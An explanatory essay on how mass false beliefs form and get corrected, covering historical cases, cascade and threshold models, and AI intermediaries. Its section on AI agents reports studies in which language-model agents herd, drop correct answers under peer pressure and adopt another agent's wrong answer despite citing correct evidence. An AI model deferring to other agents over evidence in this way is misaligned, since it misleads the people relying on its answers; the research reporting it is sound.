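# How mass belief errors get corrected, and what AI intermediaries change

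## What mass belief errors are and what counts as correcting one

In April 1954 thousands of people in and around Seattle came to believe that something was damaging their car windshields. Seattle Met's *What Pitted Seattle's Glass* (2020) reports that three cars at one intersection were found with small pits in the glass one evening in mid-April. Drivers were soon waving down patrolmen to report more, and the next day the story was on the front pages. People blamed cosmic rays, a naval radio transmitter, fallout from hydrogen-bomb tests and sand-flea eggs hatching in the glass, and the mayor asked the governor and the White House for help, according to The Japan Times' *The drone panic* (2024). Police then examined about 15,000 cars and found damage on more than 3,000. Most of the pits were on older cars. Improbable Research's *History of mystery pits* (2008), citing an essay by Alan Stein,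 notes that dealers' used cars had pits but their brand-new ones did not. The pits had been there all along, but nobody had looked for them. By 17 April reports in Washington state had nearly stopped, though they continued elsewhere, according to WGBH's *The Windshield-Pitting Mystery of 1954* (2015).

A mass belief error is a false belief that a large part of a community holds or acts on, when evidence against it exists or could be gathered. The community may be a city, a profession or the traders in one market. This definition excludes beliefs that nobody at the time could have tested. The Seattle windshield scare was a small mass belief error, and anyone there could have tested the belief by walking through a used-car lot. Sociologists of collective behaviour and psychologists have done most of the work on such episodes, which they usually call collective delusions (Bartholomew and Goode,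 2000).

Manias, bubbles, panics and moral panics are related to mass belief errors, but these terms describe feelings, conduct or prices and need not involve a false belief. A mania is a spell of intense shared excitement, usually among investors, in which money pours into something and its price climbs. Economists speak of a bubble when a price has risen higher than the asset's prospects can justify. In a panic, a sudden shared fear makes people run, sell or telephone the police. A crowd that stampedes out of a burning theatre is in a panic, for example, but is right that there is a fire. A moral panic is an exaggerated fear that some group of evildoers, or "folk devils", threatens a community's moral standards. *What Drives Mass Hysteria, Human Stampedes and Fads* (Bartholomew and Hassall, 2015) treats any attempt to villainise an entire group as a warning sign.

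A losing bet is harder to classify, because it has to be judged by the evidence people could have had when they made it, and we already know how it turned out. In the mid-1830s, investors put about £70 million into British railways, and share prices soon fell. Famous economists later judged the episode by that early fall, but the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko reports in *Charles Mackay's own extraordinary popular delusions and the Railway Mania* (2012) that the investors eventually earned more than government bonds paid. A second railway boom, in the 1840s, ruined many shareholders. In *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (2010), Odlyzko argues that trustworthy figures available at the time showed that demand would fall short, which makes the second boom an error. The first would have been a reasonable bet even if it had lost money, unless investors had ignored similar figures.

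A correction is the point at which a community stops acting on an error (correction of conduct) or stops believing it (correction of belief). The two can be generations apart, as when courts stopped trying witches while many people still believed in witchcraft. They can also happen almost together. In an interview for The New Bazaar's *Bad Bubble Behavior* (2021), the finance writer William Bernstein says that when a bubble bursts, people tend to forget what they had believed. But belief can survive a failed prophecy. Bernstein cites the psychologist Leon Festinger's study of a 1950s flying-saucer group whose predicted catastrophe never came. Many believers left, but the rest became more committed and began to recruit for the first time.

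A change in conduct is much easier to date than a change in belief, because trials stop, orders stop coming in, and people stop calling the police. Seattle's windshield reports ended within days, but the drop in calls does not show what the callers still believed about hydrogen bombs. It also does not show whether the police findings ended the scare or people just had no windshields left to check.

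### Bias in the historical record

Almost every error on a historian's list has already been corrected, because people mistake uncorrected errors for knowledge and don't think to list them. Such lists therefore can't show what share of errors gets corrected or how long an average error lasts, and a reader who generalises from them will probably think correction more dependable than it is. Writers also pick the good stories. Bartholomew and Goode, faced with an enormous literature, openly limited their survey to "the more colorful episodes".

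The best-known collection of mass belief errors is *Extraordinary Popular Delusions and the Madness of Crowds*, which the Scottish journalist Charles Mackay first published in 1841 under a slightly different title. Mackay had trouble recognizing the railway mania of his own time as a delusion. In October 1845, as editor of the *Glasgow Argus*, he contrasted the "mania of a deluded people" for South Sea Company shares in 1720 with the railways, whose foundation he called "broad and secure". He revised the book after the railway crash, but Odlyzko found that the new edition gave the railway mania little more than a footnote.

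What Mackay did include is often unreliable. In a sentence that Smithsonian Magazine reprints, he has the Dutch population of the 1630s, "even to its lowest dregs", joining the trade in tulip bulbs. The historian Anne Goldgar (2018), in *Tulipmania*, went to the Dutch archives to look for these people. She found about 285 buyers and sellers in Haarlem, the centre of the trade, among some 42,000 inhabitants, and 60 in Amsterdam among 120,000. These are undercounts, since Amsterdam's judicial records have not survived. But multiply the Haarlem figure by five and still only about one inhabitant in thirty took part. Most were merchants and master craftsmen, many of them relatives, neighbours or fellow Mennonites. Only 37 people spent more than 400 guilders. (In The Conversation's *Tulip mania*, Goldgar puts the line at 300 guilders, about a master craftsman's yearly wage.)

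Prices did collapse. On the night of 6 February 1637, Joost van Cuyck agreed in an Amsterdam tavern to pay 1,100 guilders, the price of a fairly nice house, for a pound of bulbs. By the next morning he had begun to find fault with the seller's guarantor. He had evidently just heard that a sale in Haarlem had gone badly on 3 February. But the bulbs were still in the ground and buyers owed nothing until delivery in early summer, so most of the losses were on paper. Goldgar found nobody who had been bankrupted by tulips. The lasting damage was to trust. Buyers refused to collect or pay, and many gave the sellers' notaries the same answer, "I shall do as another has done."

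A reply to Goldgar from the Foundation for Economic Education disputes this milder picture, pointing out that bankruptcies in Amsterdam doubled from 1635 to 1637 and that lawsuits over bulbs lasted for years. The lawsuits are consistent with Goldgar's account of broken promises. The bankruptcies fit it less well, but tulips may not have caused the increase, since 1636 was also a plague year. The tulip traders who appear in the bankruptcy records are mostly there as buyers of other people's houses. *Tulipmania* (2008), a review of Goldgar's book in Reviews in History, allows for "very few" bankruptcies due to tulips. Given how patchy the records are, that seems safer than claiming there were none.

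It is unclear whether the traders made an error in the sense used here. Goldgar remarks that paying a high price is not insane if the next buyer will pay more. Later readers made a better-documented error when they believed that a whole nation had gone mad and ruined itself. Goldgar traces their version to satirical songs and pamphlets of 1637. Writers later in the century picked these up, a German history of inventions repeated them, Mackay took heavily from the German book, and modern finance writers rely on Mackay. All these retellings therefore amount to roughly one hostile source. In *The Extraordinary Popular Delusion of Believing What You Read*, Zweig cites work by the economist Peter Garber that undermines two of Mackay's best stories. The tale of a sailor who ate a priceless bulb rests on a second-hand account from seventy years afterwards, and the bulb supposedly traded for a shipload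 of grain, cheese and livestock never changed hands.

Mackay also tells of a stranger who opened an office in London in 1720 for "an undertaking of great advantage, but nobody to know what it is". The man took £2,000 in deposits in five hours and left for the Continent that evening. John Carswell, who published a history of the South Sea Bubble in 1961, found no evidence that anyone had made such an offering. Odlyzko (2020), in *An undertaking of great advantage, but nobody to know what it is*, also calls the tale apocryphal, but thinks it only a slight embellishment. Newspapers that June carried an advertisement for a company "for carrying on a thing" that would profit its backers, and reported that promoters had absconded with five or six hundred pounds each. Two periodicals that summer listed the company by the description in Mackay's story, so it may have advertised after all, which would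 mean the debunking went too far.

The false belief about *The War of the Worlds* was largely that it had caused a mass panic. On 30 October 1938 the American network CBS broadcast Orson Welles's radio version of the Martian-invasion story, staged as a series of news bulletins. The *New York Times* ran the headline "Radio Listeners in Panic, Taking War Drama as Fact", quoted in the BBC's *The Halloween myth of the War of the Worlds panic*. Evidence against a mass panic was available the same night. According to the Star Tribune's *'War of the Worlds'*, a ratings survey found 98% of its respondents listening to something else or to nothing, and a Long Island newsroom that telephoned fifty people reached four listeners, none of them upset.

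The story gained academic standing in 1940, when the Princeton psychologist Hadley Cantril published a book estimating that a million Americans were frightened, according to Freethink. Cantril put the audience at six million, so by his own figures most listeners were not frightened, as the media historian W. Joseph Campbell points out in Big Think's *Halloween's Media Myth*. In *When Historians Traffic in Fake News*, Pooley and Socolow (2018) estimate that, on a generous reading, fewer than fifty people fled outside, in a country of about 130 million. Newspapers had a motive to exaggerate because radio was a growing rival, as Poynter's *Threatened by radio, newspapers exaggerated 'War of the Worlds' panic* explains. CBS's own reassuring survey deserves less weight than the ratings figures and the Long Island calls, because the network had a motive to play down any panic.

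One community can fully correct a belief while another has barely begun to. Researchers have largely dropped the panic story, but much of the public has not. In *Media myth as cliché*, Campbell (2019) describes a Salt Lake City television news programme that repeated it more than eighty years after the broadcast.

### AI between people and their sources

Almost everyone who knows about tulip mania learned of it from a book, a newspaper or a teacher rather than from a Haarlem notary's papers, and whether they ever meet Goldgar's version depends on which of these they consult. An AI intermediary is an AI system that plays the same role by finding, selecting, summarising or arguing about information on its way from a source to a person. The most familiar form is the chatbot, such as ChatGPT, which answers questions in conversation. An AI search summary is a machine-written passage at the top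 of search results. AI agents carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision and may read many pages that their users never open. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI models already "curate the information we receive", often in place of ordinary search.

Surveys from 2026 give some idea of the scale. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), from February, covers the United States, as does Pew's June survey, which is described in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026). The international figures come from *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), a chapter of the Reuters Institute's annual *Digital News Report*, which is based on a survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets, according to the University of Oxford.

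| Use | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Ever use AI chatbots | 49% of US adults | Pew Research Center |
| Use chatbots to search for information | 42% of US adults | Pew Research Center |
| Read AI search summaries | 60% of US adults | Pew Research Center |
| Use chatbots for medical advice | 20% of US adults | Pew Research Center |
| Use chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons | 34% of US adults | Kikuchi and colleagues |
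| Ever use chatbots to get news | 13% of US adults | Pew Research Center |
| Use chatbots for news every week | 10% across all markets | Reuters Institute |
| Have AI as their main news source | 1% across all markets | Reuters Institute |

The two health figures differ at least partly because the questions did. The list of eight reasons included making sense of lab results, which not everyone would call medical advice. A quarter of US adults use chatbots to work out what is causing their symptoms. Using them for news is less common and varies by country. Press Gazette's *News publishing trends for 2026* (2026) reports weekly use for news at 14% in South Korea but only 6% in the United States and 4% in Britain, with no growth in either of the latter two. For now, Americans are more likely to use an AI intermediary for health information than for news.

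Of the health users, 95% call the information at least somewhat helpful. That figure measures satisfaction, and people can be satisfied with a wrong answer. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment in which the 477 participants trusted a more conversational chatbot more, even for false health claims.

The news figures give some grounds for hope that people check what chatbots tell them. A third of those who use chatbots for news ask them to assess how reliable a source is. If people report their own habits correctly, nearly half of chatbot news users across 27 markets always or often click through to the original story. They make up only 4% of all respondents, compared with 19% who click through from a search engine, but only 9% of respondents use chatbots for news at all. Those who click through from a chatbot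 are also more likely than search users to say they want to verify what they have read.

Communities have corrected their errors in several ways. Seattle's police gathered new evidence by looking at old and new cars, and scientists do the same when they run an experiment or repeat someone else's. In Haarlem one bad sale changed what buyers would pay, and losses can persuade people whom argument has not. Where people have only been copying one another, a little public evidence may be enough to change most people's minds, and a single open dissenter can show private doubters that others share their doubts. Courts have demanded better proof before they would convict. Journalists and fact-checkers publish corrections, and people talk one another out of false beliefs, as chatbots now sometimes do. All of these ways require contrary evidence to reach the people who hold the error, from a source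 that does not share it, without someone powerful blocking it. AI intermediaries can spread that evidence faster or filter it out. They can also repeat one mistake to millions of people and later relearn it from what those people write.

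## How herds form on little evidence and why new evidence can break them

In 1637 many Dutch tulip buyers refused to pay on the grounds that others were refusing too. Copying is often sensible, because other people may know something we don't. But Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, showed that sensible copying can lead a whole community into error, even if everybody reasons perfectly and nobody minds standing out. In an information cascade, people copy earlier choices regardless of their own evidence, so later people learn nothing from each new choice.

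### The model step by step

People decide one after another whether to adopt something, say a new medicine. It either works or it doesn't, and at the start both are equally likely. Each person has a private signal, a piece of evidence that nobody else can see, which is right with probability p. Each person also sees all the earlier choices, but not the signals behind them.

In *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) call the first three people Ann, Bob and Carol. Ann has only her own signal, so she follows it, and her choice reveals it. Suppose she takes the medicine. If Bob's signal is also good, he takes it too. If his signal is bad, it exactly cancels Ann's good one, and he tosses a coin.

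Carol sees that Ann and Bob both took the medicine, but her own signal is bad. Ann's good signal cancels hers. Bob probably had a good signal too, although he may have had a bad one and tossed a coin. His choice is therefore weak evidence in favour of the medicine, and Carol takes it. She would also have taken it with a good signal, so her choice reveals nothing about her signal. The fourth person then faces the same decision she did, as does everyone after that. If Ann and Bob had made opposite choices, Carol would have known that their signals cancelled, and she would have relied on her own signal, as Ann did.

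Let p be 0.7 and suppose that the medicine works. Ann takes it with probability 0.7. Bob then takes it if his signal is good (0.7), or if his signal is bad and the coin toss comes out for taking it (0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15). The probability that both take it is 0.7 × 0.85, or 0.595. By the same reasoning, the probability that both wrongly refuse it is 0.3 × 0.65, or 0.195. In the remaining 21% of cases they split, and the next two people start again with the same odds. The chance of ending in a wrong cascade is 0.195 / (1 − 0.21), or about 24.7%. For any p the formula is (1−p)(2−p) / (2(1−p+p²)). Cascades also start quickly, and only about one queue in 2,400 gets through ten people without one.

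The same figures show that Carol reasons correctly. Two adoptions are about three times as likely if the medicine works as if it doesn't, so before considering her own signal she should put the chance that it works at 75%. Her bad signal lowers that to 57%, so the medicine is still more likely to work than not. Nothing later in the queue changes the 75%, so the thousandth person to take the medicine has no better grounds for it than Carol had.

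| How the choice gets made, with signals that are right 70% of the time | Chance of error |
|---|---|
| One person follows their own signal | 30% |
| A late arrival copies a cascade | 24.7% |
| A majority of 3 independent signals decides | 21.6% |
| A majority of 101 independent signals decides | 0.0013%, or 1 in 77,000 |

Three people who show one another their evidence thus do better than a million who can only watch one another choose. The order in which signals arrive also matters. If two good signals come before two bad ones, everybody adopts, but if the two bad ones come first, everybody refuses.

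Real queues are seldom this orderly, but some come close. The 2021 review cites a study of kidney transplants that found patients turned down good kidneys because patients ahead of them in the queue had refused them.

### Why one public fact can be enough

A cascade in this model rests on two signals, or on one signal and a coin toss. If new public evidence then points against the medicine, and is only as reliable as one person's private signal, it brings the odds close enough to even that the next person goes back to following their own signal. Evidence from a source that is right nine times in ten would switch everyone to rejecting the medicine at once. The effect is the same whether ten people or ten million have already adopted it, because all but the first few were copying.

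Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated that when signals are right 75% of the time, the thousandth person has an 81% chance of being in a correct cascade. That chance rises to 86% if, on average, one new signal becomes public for every thousand people, and to 98% if ten do.

Unlike a cascade, conformity with other causes becomes harder to dislodge with each new follower. This happens when a community punishes deviants, when everyone gains from doing the same thing (such as driving on the same side of the road), or when people just like to fit in. A belief that collapses on slight new evidence may therefore have been a cascade, but other causes probably sustain one that survives strong evidence.

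A sudden reversal alone doesn't prove a cascade, however. One of the 1992 paper's examples is a New Mexico village where growers began planting hybrid maize that yielded three times as much as their old seed. The share planting it rose from zero in 1945 to 60% in 1947, then fell to 3% two years later because the villagers had decided it tasted worse. They had eaten the maize by then, so they may have been responding to their own experience rather than breaking out of a cascade.

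### What people do in the laboratory

Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt published the best-known early laboratory test in 1997. Participants in groups of six took turns guessing which of two equally likely states was the true one, each with a private signal that was right two-thirds of the time. Anderson and Holt reported that the data supported the theory very well. Huck and Oechssler (1999), in *Informational cascades in the laboratory*, disagreed after running their own experiment, in which the rule "follow your own signal" explained participants' choices better than correct reasoning about probabilities. Anderson and Holt's data are partly consistent with this, since participants whose signal contradicted a cascade went against it more than a quarter of the time.

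That last figure comes from *Self-correcting Information Cascades*, by Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues, who suspected that six people were too few to show what happens next. They used queues of 20 and 40. A cascade formed in all 322 queues, but it stayed unbroken to the end in only 25, and in only 8 of the 116 longer ones. Of the people who broke a cascade, 84% held a signal that contradicted it, so later players could learn from their choices. When a cascade was replaced by its opposite, the switch was more often from wrong to right than the reverse.

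Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, pooled 13 such experiments, with 29,923 decisions by 2,813 participants, according to an extract in Overcoming Bias' *The Wisdom Of Others*. A player who cares only about being right should abandon a private signal as soon as it is more likely wrong than right. The average player did so only when the odds against it were better than two to one. When following others was the best choice, players earned 53% of what they could have earned, little more than they would have made by guessing. Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012), in a comment also titled *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, object that Weizsäcker estimated things the players already knew, such as how reliable their signals were, and that this could make reasonable play look irrational. Their objection is relevant to the size of the bias, but it doesn't account for the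 broken cascades in the longer queues, which can be counted directly.

This stubbornness costs the individual money but helps everyone who chooses later. In the example with p at 0.7, suppose Bob follows his own signal when the evidence is tied instead of tossing a coin. Two matching choices then always reflect two matching signals, and the chance of a wrong cascade drops from 24.7% to 15.5%. Bikhchandani and colleagues make the same point about overconfident entrepreneurs, who rely too heavily on their own judgement and so reveal information that a more modest person's choices would not.

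A wider objection is that laboratory players have no reason to prefer one answer. Outside the laboratory, people who believe something false may be frightened, may have invested their savings on the strength of the belief, or may lose friends if they voice doubts. Some may also misread what they see, as the Seattle drivers did with their pitted windshields. The cascade model describes that episode poorly, because the drivers were not ignoring their own evidence.

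In the model, learning stops for good, but in laboratory experiments it slows down and then resumes. The model is still right that a thousand people who have watched one another provide far less evidence than a thousand who looked for themselves. An outsider who sees only their choices cannot tell the two groups apart. Fresh public evidence should also have its largest effect where copying, rather than fear or interest, sustains the belief.

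### Do AI agents herd?

AI agents now often read one another's output before they produce their own, so they too can copy instead of judging. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues tested this in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (October 2026), using 168,480 agents built on 13 large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. They borrowed their design from Music Lab, a 2006 experiment in which people visited one of several separate online markets, or "worlds", all offering the same 48 unfamiliar songs. In most worlds visitors could see how often earlier visitors had downloaded each song, but in one they could not, so downloads there measured each song's own appeal.

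The agents chose among 48 newly generated songs, which they knew only by title and lyrics. Each agent was given a made-up personality with musical tastes, picked four titles, read those lyrics and decided which songs to recommend. Each language model was tested in one world where agents couldn't see others' choices, eight where they saw how many recommendations each song had received so far, and eight where they saw those counts with the most recommended songs at the top of the list.

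Agents of every model herded. When song titles were in random order, the agents' recommendations strayed on average about nine times as far from independent judgement as people's downloads had in Music Lab, and four times as far when popular songs came first. With popular songs first, the first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later success better than its appeal did for all 13 models. More capable models herded less. Models that don't reason before they answer strayed two to three times as far as those that do, and GPT-5 came close to the human figure.

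The most worrying difference between people and agents was in recovery, measured by whether the second half of the choices in each world matched the songs' appeal better than the first half. Among people, the match improved in 15 of 16 worlds. Among agents, it improved in some worlds and worsened in others, and the average change was close to zero when popular songs came first. More capable models did not always recover. Letting agents examine twelve songs instead of four reduced the herding but did not end it. The cascade model predicts such a reduction, since each agent had more evidence of its own.

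The comparison with people is rough because the human visitors listened to music and could download it, while the agents read lyrics and made recommendations. Choosing a song also has no correct answer, so the experiment tested whether popularity drifts away from taste, which is a little different from testing whether a false belief gets corrected. Each agent world ended after 720 agents, so some worlds might have recovered if they had run longer.

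Bajaj, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology*, reach the opposite conclusion about capability. They had chains of four agents decide on invented loan applications, with each agent reading what the earlier ones had written. Agents built on small models agreed about 90% of the time and corrected 20% of errors. Agents built on models with 70 billion parameters or more agreed over 99.9% of the time and corrected fewer than 0.1% of errors. The researchers attribute this to larger models writing more persuasive arguments, which later agents find harder to reject.

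These figures are weaker evidence of copying than they look. All four agents read the same application, so they had little private information to lose, and similar agents would often agree even without seeing each other's work. A better test is whether the order of the agents changes the result, which it should not if they judge independently. Depending on who went first, small models approved anywhere from 67% to more than 95% of applications, and a large model's approval rate varied by 14 percentage points. So there was copying, but on this measure the larger model did less of it, which fits the October results better than it fits the paper's own argument. The effect of order disappeared when the agents voted separately.

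It is easier to tell whether copying makes answers better or worse when the questions have known answers. Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, had four small models answer multiple-choice questions, showed them the answers of six invented peers, and let them answer again. The models abandoned 15.6% of their correct answers when the peers were divided and 62.9% when all six gave the same wrong answer. Six correct peers had a smaller effect, raising the share of wrong answers that the models corrected from 32.7% to 51.5%. Part of this difference is probably because the questions a model gets wrong are harder to begin with. The models also varied widely. When all the peers were wrong, one model gave up 95.5% of its correct answers and another only 18.4%.

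The peers in that experiment gave no reasons, and the models had no documents to consult. In *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents the evidence they needed and then passed them another agent's reasoning and answer. On questions that an agent could solve alone, the message made it switch from a right answer to a wrong one in 297 of 2,667 cases, or 11%. In the worst combination of model and task, the figure was 32%. The researchers examined 82 of these switches, and in 77 the agent had adopted the mistake in the message. Many of the agents cited the correct evidence but still gave the other agent's answer. Neither labeling the message "unverified tool output" nor telling the agent to put the evidence first made a clear difference. The agents deferred much as Carol does, but unlike her, they were wrong to do so.

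### Passing on reasons or only conclusions

The 1992 paper also considers what would happen if people could see earlier signals as well as earlier choices. Ann, Bob and Carol would behave as before, and Carol would still follow the other two if both their signals were good. But people after her would be able to see that her own signal was bad. If enough bad signals followed to outnumber the good ones, people would see that and start making the opposite choice. With enough visible signals, everyone would come to make the right choice.

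An AI intermediary can tell its users only what other people chose, or it can also pass on the signals behind those choices. If a system tells a patient only that several others have refused a kidney, it gives that patient a reason to refuse as well. If it also reports that the first patient was travelling that week and the second needed a smaller organ, those refusals no longer count against the kidney. Similarly, a chatbot that answers "most experts recommend it" reports only choices, some of which may be copies of others. If it also describes the trials behind the recommendations and points out that most of the recommendations cite the same small trial, the user can see how little evidence the consensus rests on and add what they know themselves.

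A bare count can mislead even when it is accurate. Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, showed agents a political post and told them only how many of the accounts they followed had shared it. If 2 accounts out of 10 had done so, the agents shared it at most 1% of the time. If it was 20 out of 100, they shared it between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post. The proportion was the same and the agents had learned nothing more about the post itself. (They ran on one small model, with instructions to maximise engagement, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other agents.)

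There is some direct evidence that reasons help. In one part of the experiment by Gong and colleagues, a stronger model sent long messages that ended in a wrong answer. On questions the receiving agent could not solve alone, these messages raised its score by 19 percentage points. In most of the cases where they helped, the right answer appeared somewhere in the reasoning, and the receiver found it. On questions the receiver could solve alone, similar messages lowered its score by 23 points. Reasons are therefore useful to someone who lacks them, but a confident conclusion attached to them can still override better evidence. In another test, the researchers changed only the conclusion of a message, and this shifted the answers significantly in four of nine combinations of model and task. Telling the receiver exactly where the message had gone wrong worked better than a general warning to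 be careful.

All the receivers in these tests were AI agents. For people who read AI answers, the case for passing on reasons still rests mainly on the cascade model, and it assumes that they look at the reasons. The reasons also have to be passed on without distortion. In the loan experiments, later agents refused 23% more applicants when they were given a phrase such as "slightly elevated but acceptable" than when they were given a neutral description of the same data.

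The timing of the AI's advice also matters. Suppose everyone asks the same chatbot before choosing, and it is right 71% of the time, while each person's own signal is right 70% of the time. Each person does best to follow the chatbot. But then not even Ann's choice reveals her signal, and the community is right 71% of the time instead of the 75% it would have reached if people had watched one another. Bikhchandani and colleagues proved that early public information can do this kind of harm, and wondered whether health authorities should be slow to announce sketchy findings about foods like oat bran.

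A chatbot that is right 95% of the time would leave people far better off on average. But when it was wrong, all its users would be wrong together, and so might the users of other chatbots that make the same mistakes. Their error would also be harder to correct. In an ordinary cascade, one contrary public signal is enough to make people consult their own evidence again. With this chatbot, it would take three such signals or one much stronger one. People would hear of these signals sooner if the chatbot itself reported them.

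## Dissenters and hidden doubt

In a cascade, people copy others because they think the others may know something. But people also go along with beliefs they have privately given up, because they might lose their job or their friends if they spoke out. The economist Timur Kuran calls this preference falsification. Econlib's *the prevalence of preference falsification* quotes his 1995 book *Private Truths, Public Lies*, which defines it as publicly expressing a preference other than the one a person "would express in the absence of social pressures".

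Kuran was writing mainly about political preferences, but silence can preserve a factual error in the same way. Suppose everybody in a village has come to doubt that a widow is a witch, but nobody admits it. Each doubter hears only apparent believers and wrongly concludes that the neighbours still think she is a witch, so they all go on shunning her.

### Why silence lasts and how it breaks

*Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) models the decision to speak as a trade-off between reputation and integrity. People gain more approval for a public stand the more others share it, but they feel distress if it contradicts their private view. They ignore their own effect on the outcome because one person among thousands hardly changes it.

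The simplest version gives reputation and integrity equal weight. Let x be the strength of someone's private doubt, from 0 to 1, and let S be the share of people who have openly dissented. Speaking out is worth S + x and keeping quiet is worth (1 − S) + (1 − x), so speaking out is worth more once S exceeds 1 − x. A person with a doubt of 0.9 speaks out once more than 10% of the others have. A person with a doubt of 0.6 would reject the belief in a secret ballot but stays quiet in public until more than 40% of the others have dissented.

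In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, the sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978) calls this tipping point a threshold. He uses the example of a riot, but the model applies equally well to 100 doubters in a hall. One will speak whatever happens, one will speak after one other person has, one after two others, and so on up to 99. The first speaker brings in the second, those two bring in the third, and soon all 100 have spoken.

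If somebody waiting for two speakers replaces the person who was waiting for one, the first person speaks, nobody follows, and the meeting ends with one open dissenter and 99 apparent believers. If one more person speaks, perhaps a visitor, the two people waiting for two speakers join in, and then everybody else does. In general, if r is the share who have spoken and F(r) is the share whose thresholds are no higher than r, then F(r) will have spoken by the end of the next round. The process stops where F(r) = r.

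The two halls are almost identical, so an outsider can't work out how many people believe something from how many stay silent. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) describes an extreme case in which all 100 people would speak after one other person, but nobody will go first, so nobody ever speaks. Real people don't follow their thresholds so strictly. When people in the paper's simulations acted against their thresholds about 3% of the time, groups that had been stuck could start acting without outside help, and the effect was stronger in larger groups.

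Kuran used his model to explain why revolutions surprise everyone. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Shah of Iran went into exile, a CIA study found his position very secure. Even Ayatollah Khomeini, leading the opposition from abroad, told close associates the following spring that the Shah would survive. *Now out of Never*, Kuran's later article on the 1989 revolutions in Eastern Europe, argues that people who hid their dislike of communist governments misled themselves as well as everyone else.

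These cases fit the model but don't test it well, because nobody had reliably measured private opinion beforehand. Afterwards, people who had supported the old regime had good reason to say they had always hated it, which is preference falsification in the other direction.

### When people learn what others think

A better test would measure private opinion and then reveal it. Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020) did both in *Misperceived Social Norms*. They brought 500 married men aged 18 to 35 to sessions of 30 in Riyadh, the Saudi capital. The men in each session came from the same area, and on average each knew 15 of the other 29. In an anonymous survey, 87% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. The researchers also paid the men to estimate how many in their session had agreed, and about three-quarters guessed too low.

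This is an example of what psychologists call pluralistic ignorance, in which most people privately hold a view but wrongly think that most others reject it. Whether women should be allowed to work is a question of values, but most of the men made a factual error about how the other men in the room had answered, which they could have corrected by asking. In a separate survey, men who rarely discussed the subject with male friends and relatives misjudged others' views far more than men who discussed it often.

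The researchers then told half of the men the true count. Each man could choose between an online gift card and signing his wife up for a job-matching service. Among men who were not told the count, 23% chose the service, compared with 32% of those who were. The whole increase came from men who had guessed too low. Three to five months later, 16% of the informed men said their wives had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6% of the others. The share whose wives had interviewed for one was 6% among the informed men and 1% among the others. The number of wives in work did not rise significantly, though the experiment was too small to rule out an effect.

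The men may have said only what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. To check, Bursztyn and colleagues gave some men in a national survey a list of statements and asked only how many they agreed with. Half of these men had the statement about working women on their lists, so the difference between the two groups' average counts gave the share who supported it without revealing any individual's answer. That share was 80%, close to the 82% who agreed when asked directly. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers*, a survey of students at King Saud University, largely confirms the underestimation but finds markedly different patterns for questions about how women's work affects the family. How badly people misjudge one another may therefore depend on the question.

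### One ally, or a quarter of the group

The Saudi men got their information from a researcher, but dissenters usually have to reveal their doubts themselves. The psychologist Solomon Asch studied what happens when one does. In *Opinions and Social Pressure* (1955), he describes seating a male student among six to eight others and asking them all to say aloud which of three lines matched a fourth. He had coached the others to give the same wrong answer in 12 of the 18 rounds. People judging such lines without pressure are wrong less than 1% of the time. In those 12 rounds, the 123 subjects went along with the wrong answer 36.8% of the time, although about a quarter never did.

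Some of the subjects who gave the majority's wrong answer told Asch that the majority must have been right, which is how people reason in a cascade. Others suspected that the majority were "sheep" following the first speaker but gave the wrong answer anyway, and only they were falsifying their beliefs in Kuran's sense.

Increasing the majority beyond three people made little difference, but subjects gave wrong answers only a quarter as often when one truthful partner broke its unanimity. Even when a dissenter chose a line that was further off than the majority's, errors fell to 9%. If the partner went over to the majority after six rounds, subjects gave in about as often as those who had never had a partner. They held out better if he left the room for an appointment instead.

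The basic result also holds beyond American students in the 1950s. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated the experiment with 210 people in Bern and found an error rate of 33%, or 25% when they paid for correct answers. When they used political statements instead of lines, people conformed 38% of the time. But Asch's subjects could see the lines, so even a dissenter who gave a wrong answer helped them by making them feel free to give the right one. Someone who can't check the facts may just replace the majority's error with the dissenter's.

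Changing what a whole group does takes more than one ally. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, put 194 people into ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the researchers paired people at random, showed each pair a face and asked both to type a name for it. Pairs earned money if their names matched and lost money if they didn't, so each group soon settled on one name. The researchers then added participants of their own who kept using a different one.

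In the five groups where these committed people made up less than 25% of the total, an average of only 6% of the others were using the new name at the end. In the five groups where they made up 25% to 31%, most of the others switched. In one pair of groups, a single extra committed person made the difference. But ten groups is a small sample, and Centola and colleagues warn that 25% is not a universal figure. For example, their model gives a lower figure when people have short memories.

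A name for a face is also neither true nor false, so the experiment measured how many people it takes to change conduct. Nothing in it suggests that correct minorities have an advantage over mistaken ones, so a committed quarter could just as well lead a group into error.

### The critics of the Railway Mania

A crowd caught up in a delusion may not come to its senses when dissenters speak out. The British railway boom of the 1840s had many public critics. *The Times*, by far the most influential newspaper in the country, began a campaign against new railway schemes on 1 July 1845 by asking "Whence is to come all the money". James Wilson, who founded *The Economist*, published careful estimates of what the country could afford. James Morrison, a Member of Parliament and possibly the richest person in the world, argued for controls. The writer William Aytoun published a satire about swindlers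 promoting an imaginary Highland line, and *The Times* reprinted it in full.

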